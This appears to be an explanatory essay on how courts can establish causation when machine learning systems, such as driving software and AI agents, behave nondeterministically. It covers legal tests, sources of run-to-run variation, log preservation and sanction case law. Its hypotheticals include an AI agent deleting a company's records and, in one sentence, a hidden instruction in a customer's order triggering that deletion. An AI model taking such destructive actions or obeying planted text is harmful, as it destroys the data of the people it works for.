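# Establishing causation in court when machine learning behavior cannot be reproduced

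## What must be proved and why learned systems make it hard

In a civil lawsuit, a claimant has to prove causation, the link between what the defendant did or sold and the harm that followed. When an ordinary machine hurts someone, much of the evidence survives, and an engineer can examine a snapped bolt years after the crash. Machine learning systems, such as the software that drives automated cars and the AI agents that companies give access to their files, leave less evidence. Developers fit these systems to data instead of writing instructions for how they should behave, and a system that deleted a customer's records may leave them alone when an engineer runs it again the next day. A court still has to decide whether the system, or something wrong with it, caused the loss. The legal tests differ between countries and between US states. California's are unusually well documented because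 the state publishes annotated jury instructions.

### The legal tests of causation

A but-for cause is something without which the harm would not have happened. In *Bostock v. Clayton County*, a 2020 employment discrimination case, the US Supreme Court majority said the test directs courts to "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes." An event can have many such causes. If one driver runs a red light, another turns without signaling, and the collision would not have happened without both mistakes, each mistake is a but-for cause. Courts normally have to imagine the altered outcome, since nobody can restage a collision with the red light obeyed. With software, somebody could in principle run the test by loading the same system, feeding it the same inputs and altering one thing. Much of the difficulty with learned systems arises because the parties can seldom do this.

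California jurors hear a slightly different phrase, "substantial factor". Under the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 430. Causation* (2025), a substantial factor is one that a reasonable person would consider to have contributed to the harm, and it must be more than remote or trivial. An optional last sentence adds the but-for test by excluding conduct if the same harm would have occurred without it. The two tests can give different results when two independent forces operate at once and each would have been enough to cause the harm. Suppose that two companies' software agents, working on the same server, simultaneously send commands that would each wipe the disk. Neither command is a but-for cause, because the other would have wiped the disk anyway, but a California jury may find that both were substantial factors.

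The "conduct" in that instruction is the negligent act or the defect, not just any event in the causal chain. An automated car's presence at a crossing is always a but-for cause of its hitting someone there, but the claimant must tie the harm to something wrong with the car. In *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), which the Judicial Council of California cites, the carmaker argued that the crash would have broken the plaintiff's ankles whatever the state of the car, and the state's supreme court held that the jury should have received a specific instruction on that theory. The developer of an automated car has the same defense if a pedestrian stepped out too late for any braking to help. Blaming other people's mistakes helps the developer less, because under the council's companion instruction for negligence claims, *CACI No. 431. Causation* (2025), a defendant whose negligence was a substantial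 factor in causing the harm remains responsible even if another person or event was one too.

Proximate cause also limits liability, based more on policy than on fact. Every event has causes running back indefinitely, so courts usually limit liability to harm that a reasonable person could have foreseen. A third party's later misconduct can also relieve the defendant of liability, but *CACI No. 432. Affirmative Defense* (2025) requires the defendant to prove, among other things, that this conduct was a highly unusual or extraordinary response to the situation.

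The claimant must prove causation to the civil standard of more likely than not, so the defendant wins if the probabilities are evenly balanced. The claimant does not have to eliminate every other explanation, and the California decisions describe causation in fact as a matter of "probability and common sense." An engineer would want much stronger proof before declaring a bug found. Where the question lies beyond common experience, as it will with most software, the claimant needs an expert.

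*Reference Guide on Epidemiology* (Green, Freedman and Gordis, 2011), a chapter written for US judges, explains a distinction used in cases about drugs and toxic substances. General causation means that the agent can cause the disease, and specific causation means that it did cause the disease in this person. A claimant against a software company faces the same two steps. Showing that a driving system sometimes fails to detect cyclists at dusk establishes only that it could have caused a crash of this kind.

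### Negligence and the three kinds of defect

The type of claim determines what the claimant must trace the harm to. In negligence, the claimant must identify the care that the defendant owed and show that the defendant's failure to meet that standard caused the harm. Strict product liability does not require proof of carelessness. Under the older American rule, reprinted in CALI's *Product Liability Based on Dangerous or Defective Condition*, the seller of a dangerously defective product is liable even after exercising all possible care. The claimant must still prove that the defect caused the harm.

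The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts*, an influential summary of the law from 1998, sorts defects into three categories:

- A manufacturing defect is a departure from the product's own intended design.
- A design defect exists when a reasonable alternative design would have reduced or avoided a foreseeable risk, and leaving it out made the product not reasonably safe.
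- A warning defect exists when reasonable instructions or warnings would have done the same.

Learned software fits the manufacturing defect category badly. Every copy of a model is normally identical, and no specification lists the correct output for each input, so a bad output is hard to describe as a departure from the design. A corrupted file, or the wrong version installed on one car, would be a manufacturing defect. Most claims will therefore be about design or warnings, and a design claim requires the claimant to say what the developer should have built instead.

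*Ford v. Ledesma* (2007), in the CALI casebook, shows how much courts can demand. The rear axle assembly of a nearly new pickup came apart during an accident in Austin. The owner said this had caused the crash, while Ford said it was a result of the crash. A jury awarded the owner $215,380, but the Texas Supreme Court ordered a new trial because the jurors had not been told to decide whether the truck deviated from Ford's specifications. In Texas, it said, "a specific defect must be identified by competent evidence", and a malfunction alone is generally not enough. Some other states more readily infer a defect from a malfunction. The two sides in *Ledesma* also had a broken part to argue over, which the parties in a case about a learned system may not have.

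### How a trained model turns an input into an output

In conventional software, a programmer writes the instructions that solve the problem. Machine learning developers instead collect data that represent the problem and fit a mathematical model to them, as Fernández Llorca, Charisi and colleagues (2022) explain in *Liability Regimes in the Age of AI*. The model contains many adjustable numbers, called weights. During training, a program repeatedly compares the model's outputs with the desired ones and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. After training, the software calculates an output by turning the input into numbers and combining them with the weights.

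A toy version makes the legal difficulty visible. Imagine a model that triggers a car's brakes. It receives three measurements between 0 and 1: how much the object ahead resembles a person, how much it is moving, and how much glare there is on the camera. It computes

score = 0.8 × resemblance + 0.3 × motion − 0.5 × glare

and brakes when the score exceeds 0.5. One evening the measurements are 0.9, 0.2 and 0.6. The score is 0.72 + 0.06 − 0.30 = 0.48, and the car does not brake. With glare of 0.5 the score would have been 0.53 and the car would have stopped. It would also have stopped if training had produced a first weight of 0.85, or if the engineers had put the threshold at 0.45. Each of these is a but-for cause. Meanwhile the code that multiplies and adds did exactly what its programmer intended, and there is no faulty line to find. Nor is any one of the numbers plainly wrong, since a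 lower threshold that saves this pedestrian might also make the car brake hard for a drifting plastic bag.

Real models may have billions of weights arranged in layers. Each layer's results feed the next, so the effect of any one weight depends on the others. A language model's last layer produces a probability for each possible next fragment of text. The software picks a fragment, often by a random draw, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. In an AI agent, some of that text consists of commands that other programs carry out.

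The causes of a bad output are spread across the system and its development. Rane's *The Foreseeability Paradox* lists the model's inputs, the training data and its effect on the weights, the architecture, the training objective and method, and the safety checks the developer added or omitted. Fernández Llorca and colleagues add that errors also arise because training picks up statistical associations, which need not match real causes. An image recognition system can fail on a familiar object because the lighting, viewpoint or background has changed.

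Four practical obstacles add to this difficulty. The first is nondeterminism, which means that what looks like the same system and input can produce different outputs, because of deliberate random draws or the way the hardware does arithmetic. Second, the activity log, a time-ordered record of the system's inputs, outputs and actions, may be incomplete or may never have existed. Third, the developer may have updated the model since the event. *Reference Guide on Artificial Intelligence* (Baker and Hobart, 2025), another chapter for US judges, cites accounts that Google's search algorithm changes 500 to 600 times a year. Fourth, the weights are usually secret, so only the defendant can run the system.

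### Three things that "reproducing the behavior" can mean

People who say a system's behavior cannot be reproduced may mean one of three things. They may mean that they cannot repeat the exact event by rerunning the system on the recorded inputs and getting the same output. They may mean that they cannot show how often the system acts that way, which takes many runs from the same recorded point and a count of the results. Or they may mean that they cannot identify what in the input, the weights or the surrounding software produced the output.

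Measuring how often a system fails, reproducing a failure and explaining it are separate tasks. A system might consistently fail in about one run out of fifty, even though no one can trigger the failure on demand. An exact replay might show the same failure a thousand times without revealing why it happens. Medicine has a similar division of labor. The National Academies' *Prologue to the Reference Guide on Exposure Science and Exposure Assessment* (2025) contrasts epidemiology, which looks for changes in how often a disease occurs in a population, with toxicology, much of which looks for the mechanism by which a substance causes harm.

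A claim may need only one of the three. Suppose a company lets an AI agent tidy its order records, and the agent deletes them. The log shows the deletion command and no sign that anyone else was involved. The company alleges that the vendor had just switched the agent to a new version after skipping tests that would have stopped the release. Experts run each version 10,000 times on the same task. The old version deletes the records in two runs and the new one in 200. If those runs match the conditions of the real event, the deletion very probably would not have happened without the switch. The company can then prove causation without recreating the agent's exact commands or learning why the new version deletes records.

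Different allegations would require different proof. If the company claimed that a sentence hidden in a customer's order triggered the deletion, it would need evidence of the mechanism. If the log held the inputs but not the command, and the vendor blamed an employee for the deletion, an exact replay would be the most persuasive evidence.

### Whether opaque models defeat the tests

Bathaee (2018) makes the best-known argument that the law cannot cope with learned systems, in *The Artificial Intelligence Black Box and the Failure of Intent and Causation*. One of the argument's two parts concerns proximate cause. A model may find patterns that no human could perceive, so even its creator may be unable to foresee what it will do. If the creator cannot foresee it, neither can a reasonable person, and a test based on foreseeability becomes "an arbitrary cutoff for liability."

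The other part concerns tests that connect particular conduct to particular harm. Bathaee imagines an investment fund whose AI buys shares in a company that has lied about a research project. To win a fraud claim, the fund must show that it relied on the lie. If the AI is a "weak" black box, an expert can loosely rank its inputs by how much they mattered. To show that the lie could have decided the purchase, the fund also needs a snapshot, a copy of the model from the time of the purchase. If the AI is a "strong" black box, an expert cannot produce even a loose ranking, and in Bathaee's view nobody can tell whether the lie carried any weight, with or without a snapshot. Bathaee rejects both compulsory transparency and general strict liability as remedies, and proposes a sliding scale on which a system's creator or user should be more readily liable the more opaque and unsupervised the system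 is.

The reliance example is harder than most injury claims because it requires proof of what influenced the decision. But opacity seems to be less of an obstacle than Bathaee suggests. Given the snapshot and the original inputs, an expert could apply the but-for test without reading the weights, by replacing the false research figures with true ones, running the model again (many times, if its outputs vary) and seeing whether it still buys. A fund that had discarded the model could not do this, even if the model had been fairly transparent.

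Kim (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence Should Not Become a “Black Hole” for Human Agency*, argues against treating the AI as the thing to be explained. When a brick falls on a pedestrian, gravity, bad engineering and the pedestrian's route may all have played a part, and courts look for the human conduct that mattered. Kim treats harm from AI the same way, calling it "AI-mediated". If a self-driving car leaves the road, the cause is its parameters and current input, and those parameters result from people's choices of model, training data and learning algorithm. Human control over the outcome is spread among many parties, which makes these cases hard, but tort law has long dealt with multiple and uncertain causes.

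Rane agrees with Bathaee that ordinary people cannot predict what these systems will do, and doubts that even the creators of a self-driving car could say exactly what went wrong in a crash. But Rane reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about foreseeability. Creators know that their systems misbehave in unexpected ways and have the means to test for it, so Rane argues that courts should ask what they knew and what they would have learned from proper testing. This fits how courts already treat foresight, since a defendant generally has to foresee the kind of harm, not exactly how it will happen. A developer may know that some combination of glare and posture will hide a pedestrian from its software without knowing which one.

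The reply is convincing about where claimants should look for evidence, but less so about whether they will find any. Kim writes that current techniques give the same output for the same input "if all relevant conditions are reproduced". That is hard to do when the log is incomplete and the model has been replaced. Kim also accepts that the approach depends on developers documenting training and operation and on claimants getting access to the records. Fernández Llorca and colleagues worked through hypothetical accidents with cleaning robots, delivery drones and classroom robots, assuming a cooperative defendant that hands over its documentation, training data and logs. They still expected experts to struggle to prove a defect or a fault, and recommended lightening the victim's burden of proof.

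## Finding out why a second run differs from the first

Kim points out that a model repeats its output when all the relevant conditions are the same, so an expert has to find out what those conditions were. For a language model, they include the random draws, the order in which the hardware added numbers, the other requests on the server, the type of chip and any external data the model read. For a vehicle, they also include the timing of messages between its components. Engineers can record or remove nearly all of these sources of variation, though doing so sometimes slows the system considerably. A defendant may therefore be calling a system unpredictable only because nobody recorded the conditions.

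### Random sampling

At each step a language model gives every possible text fragment, or token, a score, and the software converts the scores into the probabilities for its random draw:

probability of token *i* = exp(*zᵢ* / *T*) ÷ the sum of exp(*zⱼ* / *T*) over all tokens *j*

A language model scores each possible next token, and a setting called the temperature controls how much chance enters the choice. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives the example of a customer service agent that can look up an order, escalate the case, ask a question or deny the request, with scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0 respectively. The agent denies the request 1.9% of the time at a temperature of 1, 7.9% at 2 and about 0.1% at 0.5. The model's weights are the same throughout, so whoever chose the temperature may have made a harmful action many times more likely.

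The draws normally come from a pseudo-random number generator, a program that turns a starting number, the seed, into a sequence that looks random. The same seed always gives the same sequence, so Hydari and Iqbal warn against treating "stochastic" as a synonym for "unrepeatable". If the operator kept the seed and the settings, an engineer can repeat the draws. If the seed is gone but the model's text is in the log, an expert can feed that text back through the model and compute how probable each token was.

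Engineers can also remove the random draws by setting the temperature to 0, which makes the software always take the token with the highest score. Even then, the same prompt often gives different answers on different runs.

### Rounding

Computers store numbers to a limited number of digits, so the order of an addition can change its result. For example, a computer evaluates (0.1 + 1e20) − 1e20 as 0, where 1e20 is a 1 followed by twenty zeros. The usual format holds about 16 significant digits, so the 0.1 is lost when the computer adds it to the much larger number. Moving the brackets to make 0.1 + (1e20 − 1e20) changes the answer to 0.1. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* uses this example because a language model adds up very long lists of numbers. The graphics chips (GPUs) that run most models split each list into parts, and the order of addition depends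 on the split.

Developers commonly run models in a compact number format called BF16, which makes the problem worse. BF16 stores only seven binary digits after the leading one, so neighboring values between 8 and 16 are 8 × 2⁻⁷ = 0.0625 apart. If two tokens have scores of 10.001 and 10.000, both round to 10.000, and software typically breaks the tie by choosing the token that comes earlier in the vocabulary. A difference of 0.0001 in the higher score can also change which token is chosen if that score is near 10.03125, halfway between two BF16 values. If one order of addition gives 10.0312, the score rounds down to 10.000 and ties with the other token's score, but if another order gives 10.0313, it rounds up to 10.0625 and remains the higher score.

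In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested four models at temperature 0 on 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. Across the 12, one small reasoning model's accuracy on competition mathematics problems had a standard deviation of about nine percentage points, and the length of its answers varied by up to 9,000 tokens. At one point where two answers diverged, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one run, while in the other "have" led by 0.01 percentage points. On a second mathematics test, more than 90% of the model's answers diverged at some point when it ran in BF16, compared with 2.2% in FP32, a format with 23 binary digits after the leading one. However, FP32 doubles the memory and running time. A compromise called LayerCast stores the weights in 16 bits but calculates in 32, which kept divergence below 3.4% with a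 third less memory than full FP32.

Rounding also matters when the temperature is above 0, because a slightly different probability can make the same random draw select a different token. *Beyond Reproducibility* (Fu, Martínez and colleagues, 2026) found that token probabilities change noticeably when they are between 0.1 and 0.9, and very little when they are close to 0 or 1. The pattern was similar across four models and on both NVIDIA and Huawei chips. An expert can use this to find the steps in a single run where rounding could have changed the token. If every token of an agent's deletion command had a probability close to 1, rounding is unlikely to explain the command itself, though an earlier, less certain token may have led the agent to it.

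### Other requests on the same server

A chip that adds the same numbers in the same order makes the same rounding error each time, so rounding alone can't explain why two runs differ. Thinking Machines Lab repeated one large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU and got identical results. The order changes in practice because servers process several customers' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects how the chip splits its sums. A customer's answer can therefore depend on how busy the server was.

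The lab sent a large Qwen model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 distinct answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". The lab then substituted routines that add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, and all 1,000 answers were identical.

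An operator could in principle record the makeup of every batch, but customers of a hosted model never see it. Making the output independent of the batch is more practical, but it slows the model down. In the lab's timing test, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 55 with the first deterministic version and 42 after some improvement. *LLM-42* (2026) reports larger slowdowns: one core routine ran 63% slower, and a single request that needed determinism cut the output of its whole batch by 56%. It proposes generating text the fast way, checking it against a replay in a fixed order and rolling back any mismatch, so that only the requests that need determinism require the extra work. *CoRun* (2026) traces most of the slowdown to matrix multiplication and attention, the step that relates tokens to one another, and uses padding to keep the faster standard multiplication routines. Developers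 have a commercial reason not to run everything deterministically, but that reason is weaker for an agent that can delete records or move money.

A setting labeled "deterministic" does not guarantee that a second run will match the first. *Vosti* (2026) tested these settings in two server programs, vLLM and SGLang, while varying the batch size, the way the server divided long prompts and its reuse of earlier calculations. Both programs still produced mismatched scores. The paper's system passed all 5,488 of its exact comparisons across seven models, so full determinism is achievable. Still, an expert should test the actual server before relying on a replay.

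### Different chips

Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, ran three models at temperature 0 on three types of NVIDIA GPU. In ordinary BF16, between 31% and 100% of the problems in each test produced different text on at least one pair of GPU types. The chips split their sums differently, and their fast matrix units do the arithmetic in different, undocumented ways.

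The team then fixed the order of every addition in the model's main layers and used only operations that every chip must perform identically. This removed the differences in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and test. In the twelfth, one problem (0.08%) still differed. The method ran 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as LayerCast, but it does not use the fast matrix units, so the multiplications were typically 2.4 times slower when generating text and 5.6 times slower when reading a prompt.

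Using the same type of chip again is easier. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) obtained bit-for-bit identical results from identical models and inputs after fixing the GPU model, the software versions, the number format and the way the work was divided among GPUs. An expert with a configuration record of these details can attempt an exact replay, but if the case reaches trial years later, the expert may have to find a retired chip.

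### Web pages, tool results and the date

An AI agent also reads web pages, databases and the results of its own commands, and fixing the random seed does not keep those the same. Such changes can be easy to miss. Cooper and colleagues found that the software for one model inserted the current date into the model's instructions, so tests that ran past midnight gave it a different input. Outputs from different GPUs then differed on up to 37.6% of prompts where they would otherwise have matched, and the team could easily have blamed the hardware. An expert who reruns an agent months after an incident could make that mistake.

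The remedy is to give the agent the recorded pages and tool results instead of live ones. This works as long as the agent makes the same requests as before. If it sends the database a new query in the second run, there is no recorded reply, and the expert needs a copy of the database from the day of the first run or has to estimate what it would have returned.

### How small differences add up

A long run can fail to repeat even when each step is very reliable. If each of 1,000 steps repeats with probability 0.999, independently of the others, the whole run repeats with probability 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37. More generally, if each of *L* steps independently has a probability *p* of changing, the chance of at least one change is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*L*. Cooper and colleagues used this formula to predict how often their models would diverge, and their predictions were typically about 1.5 times the measured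 rates.

A replay is more likely to match the original run exactly if it starts shortly before the harmful act. If each step has a 99.9% chance of repeating exactly, an expert who restores the recorded state 50 steps before the act has about a 95% chance of an exact repeat (0.999⁵⁰). *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (Valle, Ali and Arrieta, 2026) reports a related effect in simulations of an elevator system and a small rover. When a failing test was cut down to the events that seemed to produce the failure, the failure often recurred more reliably than in the original test.

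In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), repeated runs of one coding agent typically diverged at the fifth token at normal temperature and at the 56th at temperature 0. Runs with different text can still take the same actions. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) found that across 1,140 runs by six models, agents reliably chose the same tools in the same order. The details they passed to those tools varied, but this had no significant effect on whether they succeeded.

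In other settings, the details cause the harm. *Same Patient, Different Order* (2026) gave clinical agents the same case repeatedly. In one setup, the agent placed orders in 43 sets of identical runs, and values differed within 28 of those sets, including a different medication in five and a different dose in three. Across all the setups, the orders varied in 38 sets while the pass-or-fail verdict stayed the same, and 36 of those sets failed every time, so an agent can fail consistently without repeating exactly the same mistake.

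Totals can also vary much less than individual answers. *MemCode* (2026) ran 1,540 questions six times at temperature 0 through a system built on a hosted OpenAI model, and the best and worst runs differed by only 13 correct answers. This steadiness makes resampling useful when exact replay fails.

### Sensor timing and parallel programs in vehicles

A vehicle's driving software usually consists of many programs running in parallel, which do tasks such as reading the cameras, estimating the car's position and planning its path. They send each other messages, and the order in which the messages arrive can change what the car does. ROS 2, a common framework for robots, starts whichever piece of code receives its message first. *Deterministic Execution of ROS 2 Applications via Lingua Franca* (2026) explains that this order depends on network delays, how long each program takes and when each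 timer started.

*Xronos* (2022) examined Autoware.Auto, a ROS-based driving system. One of its components stores the latest gear report and calculates a new trajectory when it receives a report of the vehicle's motion. If the motion report arrives before a gear report that was sent earlier, the component plans with the old gear. Such reorderings became far more common when the researchers flooded the system with messages, so a busy computer on the road may behave differently from an idle one on a test bench.

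Engineers can design a system so that the same inputs always produce the same behavior. *One Behavior, Out of Order* (Huang, Khodabandeloo and colleagues, 2026) does this by making every component read its inputs and write its outputs at set instants. For a vehicle without that design, a record of the messages between its driving modules may be enough to reproduce a failure. *DeFT* (Huai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) captured these messages during simulated trips and fed them to the planning module on its own. The replays reproduced the same 658 collision failures deterministically, in 44% to 78% less time. A crash investigator with equivalent records could replay the car's planning decision without recreating the camera timing or the traffic.

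### When the simulator itself varies

Without such records, the expert may have to simulate the scene, and simulators are themselves nondeterministic. Chance, Ghobrial and colleagues (2021), in *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification*, ran each of six scenarios 1,000 times in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. The paths of cars and pedestrians deviated from their average by as much as 59 centimeters. They stayed within the team's one-centimeter tolerance only before a collision and with the computer at no more than 75% of its capacity. *Beyond Infraction Scores* (2026) also found that runs matched exactly until a collision, but that CARLA produced driving scores of 53.7 and 32.2 with the same seed and even an identical command. Simulation is therefore fairly well suited to a dispute over whether the car should have braked earlier, but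 less so to one over injuries that depend on how the vehicles moved after the first impact.

Other setups vary more. *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Amini, Naseri and Nejati, 2023) covers two simulators. Valle and colleagues cite its finding that reruns varied substantially in 4% to 68% of the tests, depending on the configuration.

Rare variation is easy to miss. In an early trial by Chance and colleagues, 997 of 1,000 runs were practically identical and three deviated by more than about 10 centimeters. At that rate, an expert who made only 100 runs would have a 74% chance of seeing no such deviation. Ordinary software has the same problem. *Evaluating Shaker for Flaky Test Detection in Python Projects* (2026) reran on different hardware 137 software tests known to pass on some runs and fail on others, and 61 passed every time in up to 100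 attempts. So a defendant's expert who gets consistent results in a laboratory has not shown that the system was consistent on the road.

A perfectly repeatable simulation could still be inaccurate. In *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025) tested one lane-keeping system on the same virtual road in three simulators. The car stayed in its lane in one simulator but left it in the other two.

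### A checklist for claims that a run cannot be repeated

When a party tells a court that a system's behavior cannot be reproduced, an expert can check each possible source of the difference between runs. If an item in the middle column is missing, it is accurate to say instead that nobody recorded it or that the operator chose not to run the system repeatably. Only the last column lists things that even the most careful operator could not have preserved.

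| Source of the difference | "Was not recorded" if this is missing | "Cannot be repeated in principle" |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | Seed, generator state and temperature | Nothing |
| Rounding and batching | Makeup of each batch, unless the server's results do not depend on it | Nothing |
| Chips and software | GPU type and number, software versions, number format | Nothing, while working chips of that type exist |
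| Web pages, tools and dates | Copies of everything the model received | Live replies to requests that the agent never made |
| Parallel programs in a vehicle | Order and times of the messages between components | Nothing |
| The road scene | Sensor data as the software received it | How other people would have reacted to different driving |

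## Preserving the logs and the version that acted

An expert can replay an event only if somebody kept the inputs, settings and software behind it. Most of this material exists when the harm occurs, but much of it then disappears without anyone meaning to destroy evidence, as computers reuse memory, servers delete old logs on a schedule, and engineers replace models. Courts can penalize some of these losses, but penalties don't restore the evidence, so claimants should first try to preserve whatever will disappear soonest.

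### What to secure first

Device memory is the most urgent evidence to preserve. A model server holds the state of its random number generator and the makeup of the current batch for a fraction of a second, and both are lost unless the operator's software records them. Vehicles keep more data. The event data recorder stores a few seconds of speed and braking data around a crash, and the driving computer may also hold video and messages between its modules. Further driving can overwrite some of this, so the owner should leave the car switched off until an expert has copied its storage. In one Florida case against Tesla, the company failed to produce crash data that the plaintiffs then recovered from the car's computer.

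Rolling logs usually last for days or months. According to Lightcap (2025), in *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands*, OpenAI normally removes deleted chats within 30 days and removes the inputs and outputs of business customers' software from its logs after 30 days. Some business customers have "zero data retention" agreements, under which OpenAI never logs their traffic. If such a customer's agent causes harm, the only activity log is the one the customer kept.

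The web pages, databases and tool results that an agent read can change at any time, though backups and web archives may hold copies. If an agent deletes its company's records, the company should copy the damaged database before restoring them, because restoring over it can erase the traces of what the agent did.

The deployed model consists of the weights, code, hidden instructions, settings and safety filters that together served the user. This combination lasts until the next update, which may come the same night. The weights can last indefinitely because they are ordinary files. A model with a trillion weights in a 16-bit format takes up two terabytes, which fits on one hard drive. But an expert who has several old sets of weights still needs the configuration record to know which set was running.

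### When the duty to preserve begins

In US federal courts, the duty to preserve evidence begins when litigation is "pending or reasonably foreseeable" (*Order Granting Motion for Sanctions*, U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2020), which can be well before anyone files a lawsuit. The order came in *WeRide v. Huang*, a trade secrets dispute between two self-driving startups. WeRide fired an engineer, Kun Huang, on July 31, 2018 for recruiting colleagues to a rival, and sued four months later. The judge held that a reasonable person in Huang's position would have foreseen litigation on the day he was fired (Orrick, *Spoliation by Self-Driving Startup Leads to Terminating Sanctions*, 2020).

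A fatal car crash makes a lawsuit foreseeable immediately, but a harmful answer from a chatbot with millions of users may not, because the company may not know that anyone was hurt. If the company deletes logs after 30 days, the log can be gone before the company has any duty to keep it. The claimant's lawyer should therefore quickly send a preservation letter that identifies the event and lists the evidence. For a learned system, the list should include the model version, hidden instructions, sampling settings, tool results and filter scores, because an engineer asked for "all logs" might save the conversation but not the model.

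The preservation letter should also go to every company that holds part of the evidence. A business that runs an agent on another company's model may not have the weights or the server records. If nobody is suing the model's vendor, it generally has no duty to preserve them until a contract, subpoena or court order creates one.

### What a court can do about lost data

Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 37(e) sets out what a federal court can do when a party loses electronic data. Under its text, which the e-Discovery Team reproduces, the court first has to find that the party should have preserved the data for litigation, that it failed to take reasonable steps, and that no other discovery can restore or replace what it lost. The available remedies then depend on the court's findings:

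- If the loss prejudiced the other side, the court may order measures "no greater than necessary to cure the prejudice". It might let the claimant tell the jury about the loss, or make the defendant pay for tests on the closest surviving version.
- If the party intended to deprive the other side of the data, the court may presume that the data were unfavorable to that party, tell the jury that it may or must presume so, or end the case by dismissal or default judgment.

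An adverse inference is a presumption that missing evidence was unfavorable. *Rule 37(e)* (2015), an article in the journal *Judicature*, recounts that several federal appeals courts had allowed one for negligence alone before the current rule took effect in December 2015. The committee that drafted the rule expressly rejected that approach in a note that Logikcull quotes, because people who destroy evidence on purpose usually expect it to hurt them, while careless people may lose evidence that would have helped them. According to a passage of the note in Skadden (2018), a finding of intent also supports an inference that the loss prejudiced the opponent.

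A jury can infer more from a missing log if the company deleted it on purpose. Suppose, for illustration, that half of all incident logs would hurt the company that holds them. If careless companies lose 10% of their logs regardless of content, half of the lost logs are harmful, the same share as among all logs, so the jury can't infer anything about a log's content from its loss. If dishonest companies delete 40% of the harmful logs and 2% of the harmless ones, about 95% of the deleted logs are harmful.

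The intent requirement is hard for claimants to meet in cases about learned systems, because developers usually replace models for ordinary business reasons. The rule also covers only data that a party lost, so it doesn't apply to an operator who never recorded the random seed, however useful the seed would have been. It doesn't apply in state courts, which have their own rules, or to physical evidence. If a carmaker carelessly scraps a crashed car's computer, the parties may therefore argue about whether the important loss was the hardware or the data on it.

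### WeRide v. Huang

In *WeRide*, nobody could establish which version of the software had run. WeRide alleged that its former chief executive, Jing Wang, had founded a competitor, AllRide, that used WeRide's stolen source code. AllRide had shown a promotional video in October 2018 in which its car stopped for pedestrians and changed lanes to pass a slower vehicle. WeRide's expert thought that such a young company could not have developed these abilities on its own. The central question was which code the car in the video had been running.

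AllRide handed over code that it said was the right version. One of its engineers testified that the car had measured the speed of the vehicle ahead and decided to pass if that vehicle was slow enough. But WeRide's expert found that the code could not make such decisions. AllRide then explained that the car had relied on files of preset coordinates, which the company had not kept.

AllRide's expert found no sign of tampering in the code or its automatic change log, but the log came from the same code that WeRide was challenging, so it could not show whether different code had been in the car. The engineers' weekly reports listed the files they had worked on and might have settled the question. AllRide had kept these reports only as emails, and its server deleted all email after 90 days, a setting AllRide said saved a few hundred dollars a month.

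AllRide left the setting on after WeRide sued and kept it on for almost three months after the court ordered it not to destroy evidence. It also deleted individual email accounts, wiped former employees' laptops and adopted an app with self-erasing messages. Judge Edward Davila inferred from this pattern that AllRide had acted intentionally. He applied the ordinary civil standard of more likely than not, although courts disagree about whether such a severe penalty requires stronger proof.

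Davila found that the lost emails had made it impossible to tell whether the code was fake. AllRide proposed an instruction allowing jurors to draw an adverse inference, but Davila considered this too mild because WeRide would still have had no evidence to rebut AllRide's story. Orrick reports that the judge struck the answers of AllRide, Wang and Huang, entered default against all three and ordered them to pay WeRide's costs of bringing the motion. Lawyers call penalties that end a case this way terminating sanctions.

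Few defendants will behave as badly as AllRide, but many will have to prove that the model they hand over is the one that acted. An operator can make this easy to check by logging a cryptographic hash of the model file with each event. A hash is a short string computed from a file, and changing even one weight would almost certainly change it. An expert can later compute the hash of the model the defendant produced and compare it with the logged hash. The operator should send each log entry to an outside party as it is made, so that nobody can replace the model and change the log to match without being detected.

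### The OpenAI order and users' privacy

Saving everything burdens people outside the lawsuit. The New York Times and other news organizations are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement and wanted ChatGPT's logs as evidence of how the system used their articles. They alleged that OpenAI had been deleting a significant portion of the logs since December 27, 2023, according to *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, May 16, 2025).

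Magistrate Judge Ona Wang at first refused to order OpenAI to preserve all of its output logs. In January 2025, the judge asked whether OpenAI could separate or anonymize the chats that users had asked it to delete, and OpenAI cited its users' wishes and privacy laws around the world. By May, OpenAI still had not said whether it would save this material without an order. The order in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation* (Wang, May 13, 2025) directed the company to keep and segregate all output logs that it would otherwise delete, including those it would erase at users' request or to comply with privacy laws.

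In its formal objection, *The New York Times Company v. Microsoft Corporation et al* (2025), OpenAI called the order to preserve user data "sweeping" and "unprecedented" and argued that it threatened the privacy of hundreds of millions of users without evidence to justify it. District Judge Sidney Stein left the order in place in June. He thought it permissible to infer that some users would delete chats because they were using ChatGPT to infringe copyrights, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025).

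If people are more likely to delete conversations in which something went wrong, the surviving logs will understate how often the system fails, and collecting more of them won't correct the bias. An injury claimant whose case depends on the failure rate may therefore need other users' deleted conversations as well as the victim's own. Keeping a random sample of conversations with names removed would reduce the intrusion on users' privacy, although people often identify themselves in what they type.

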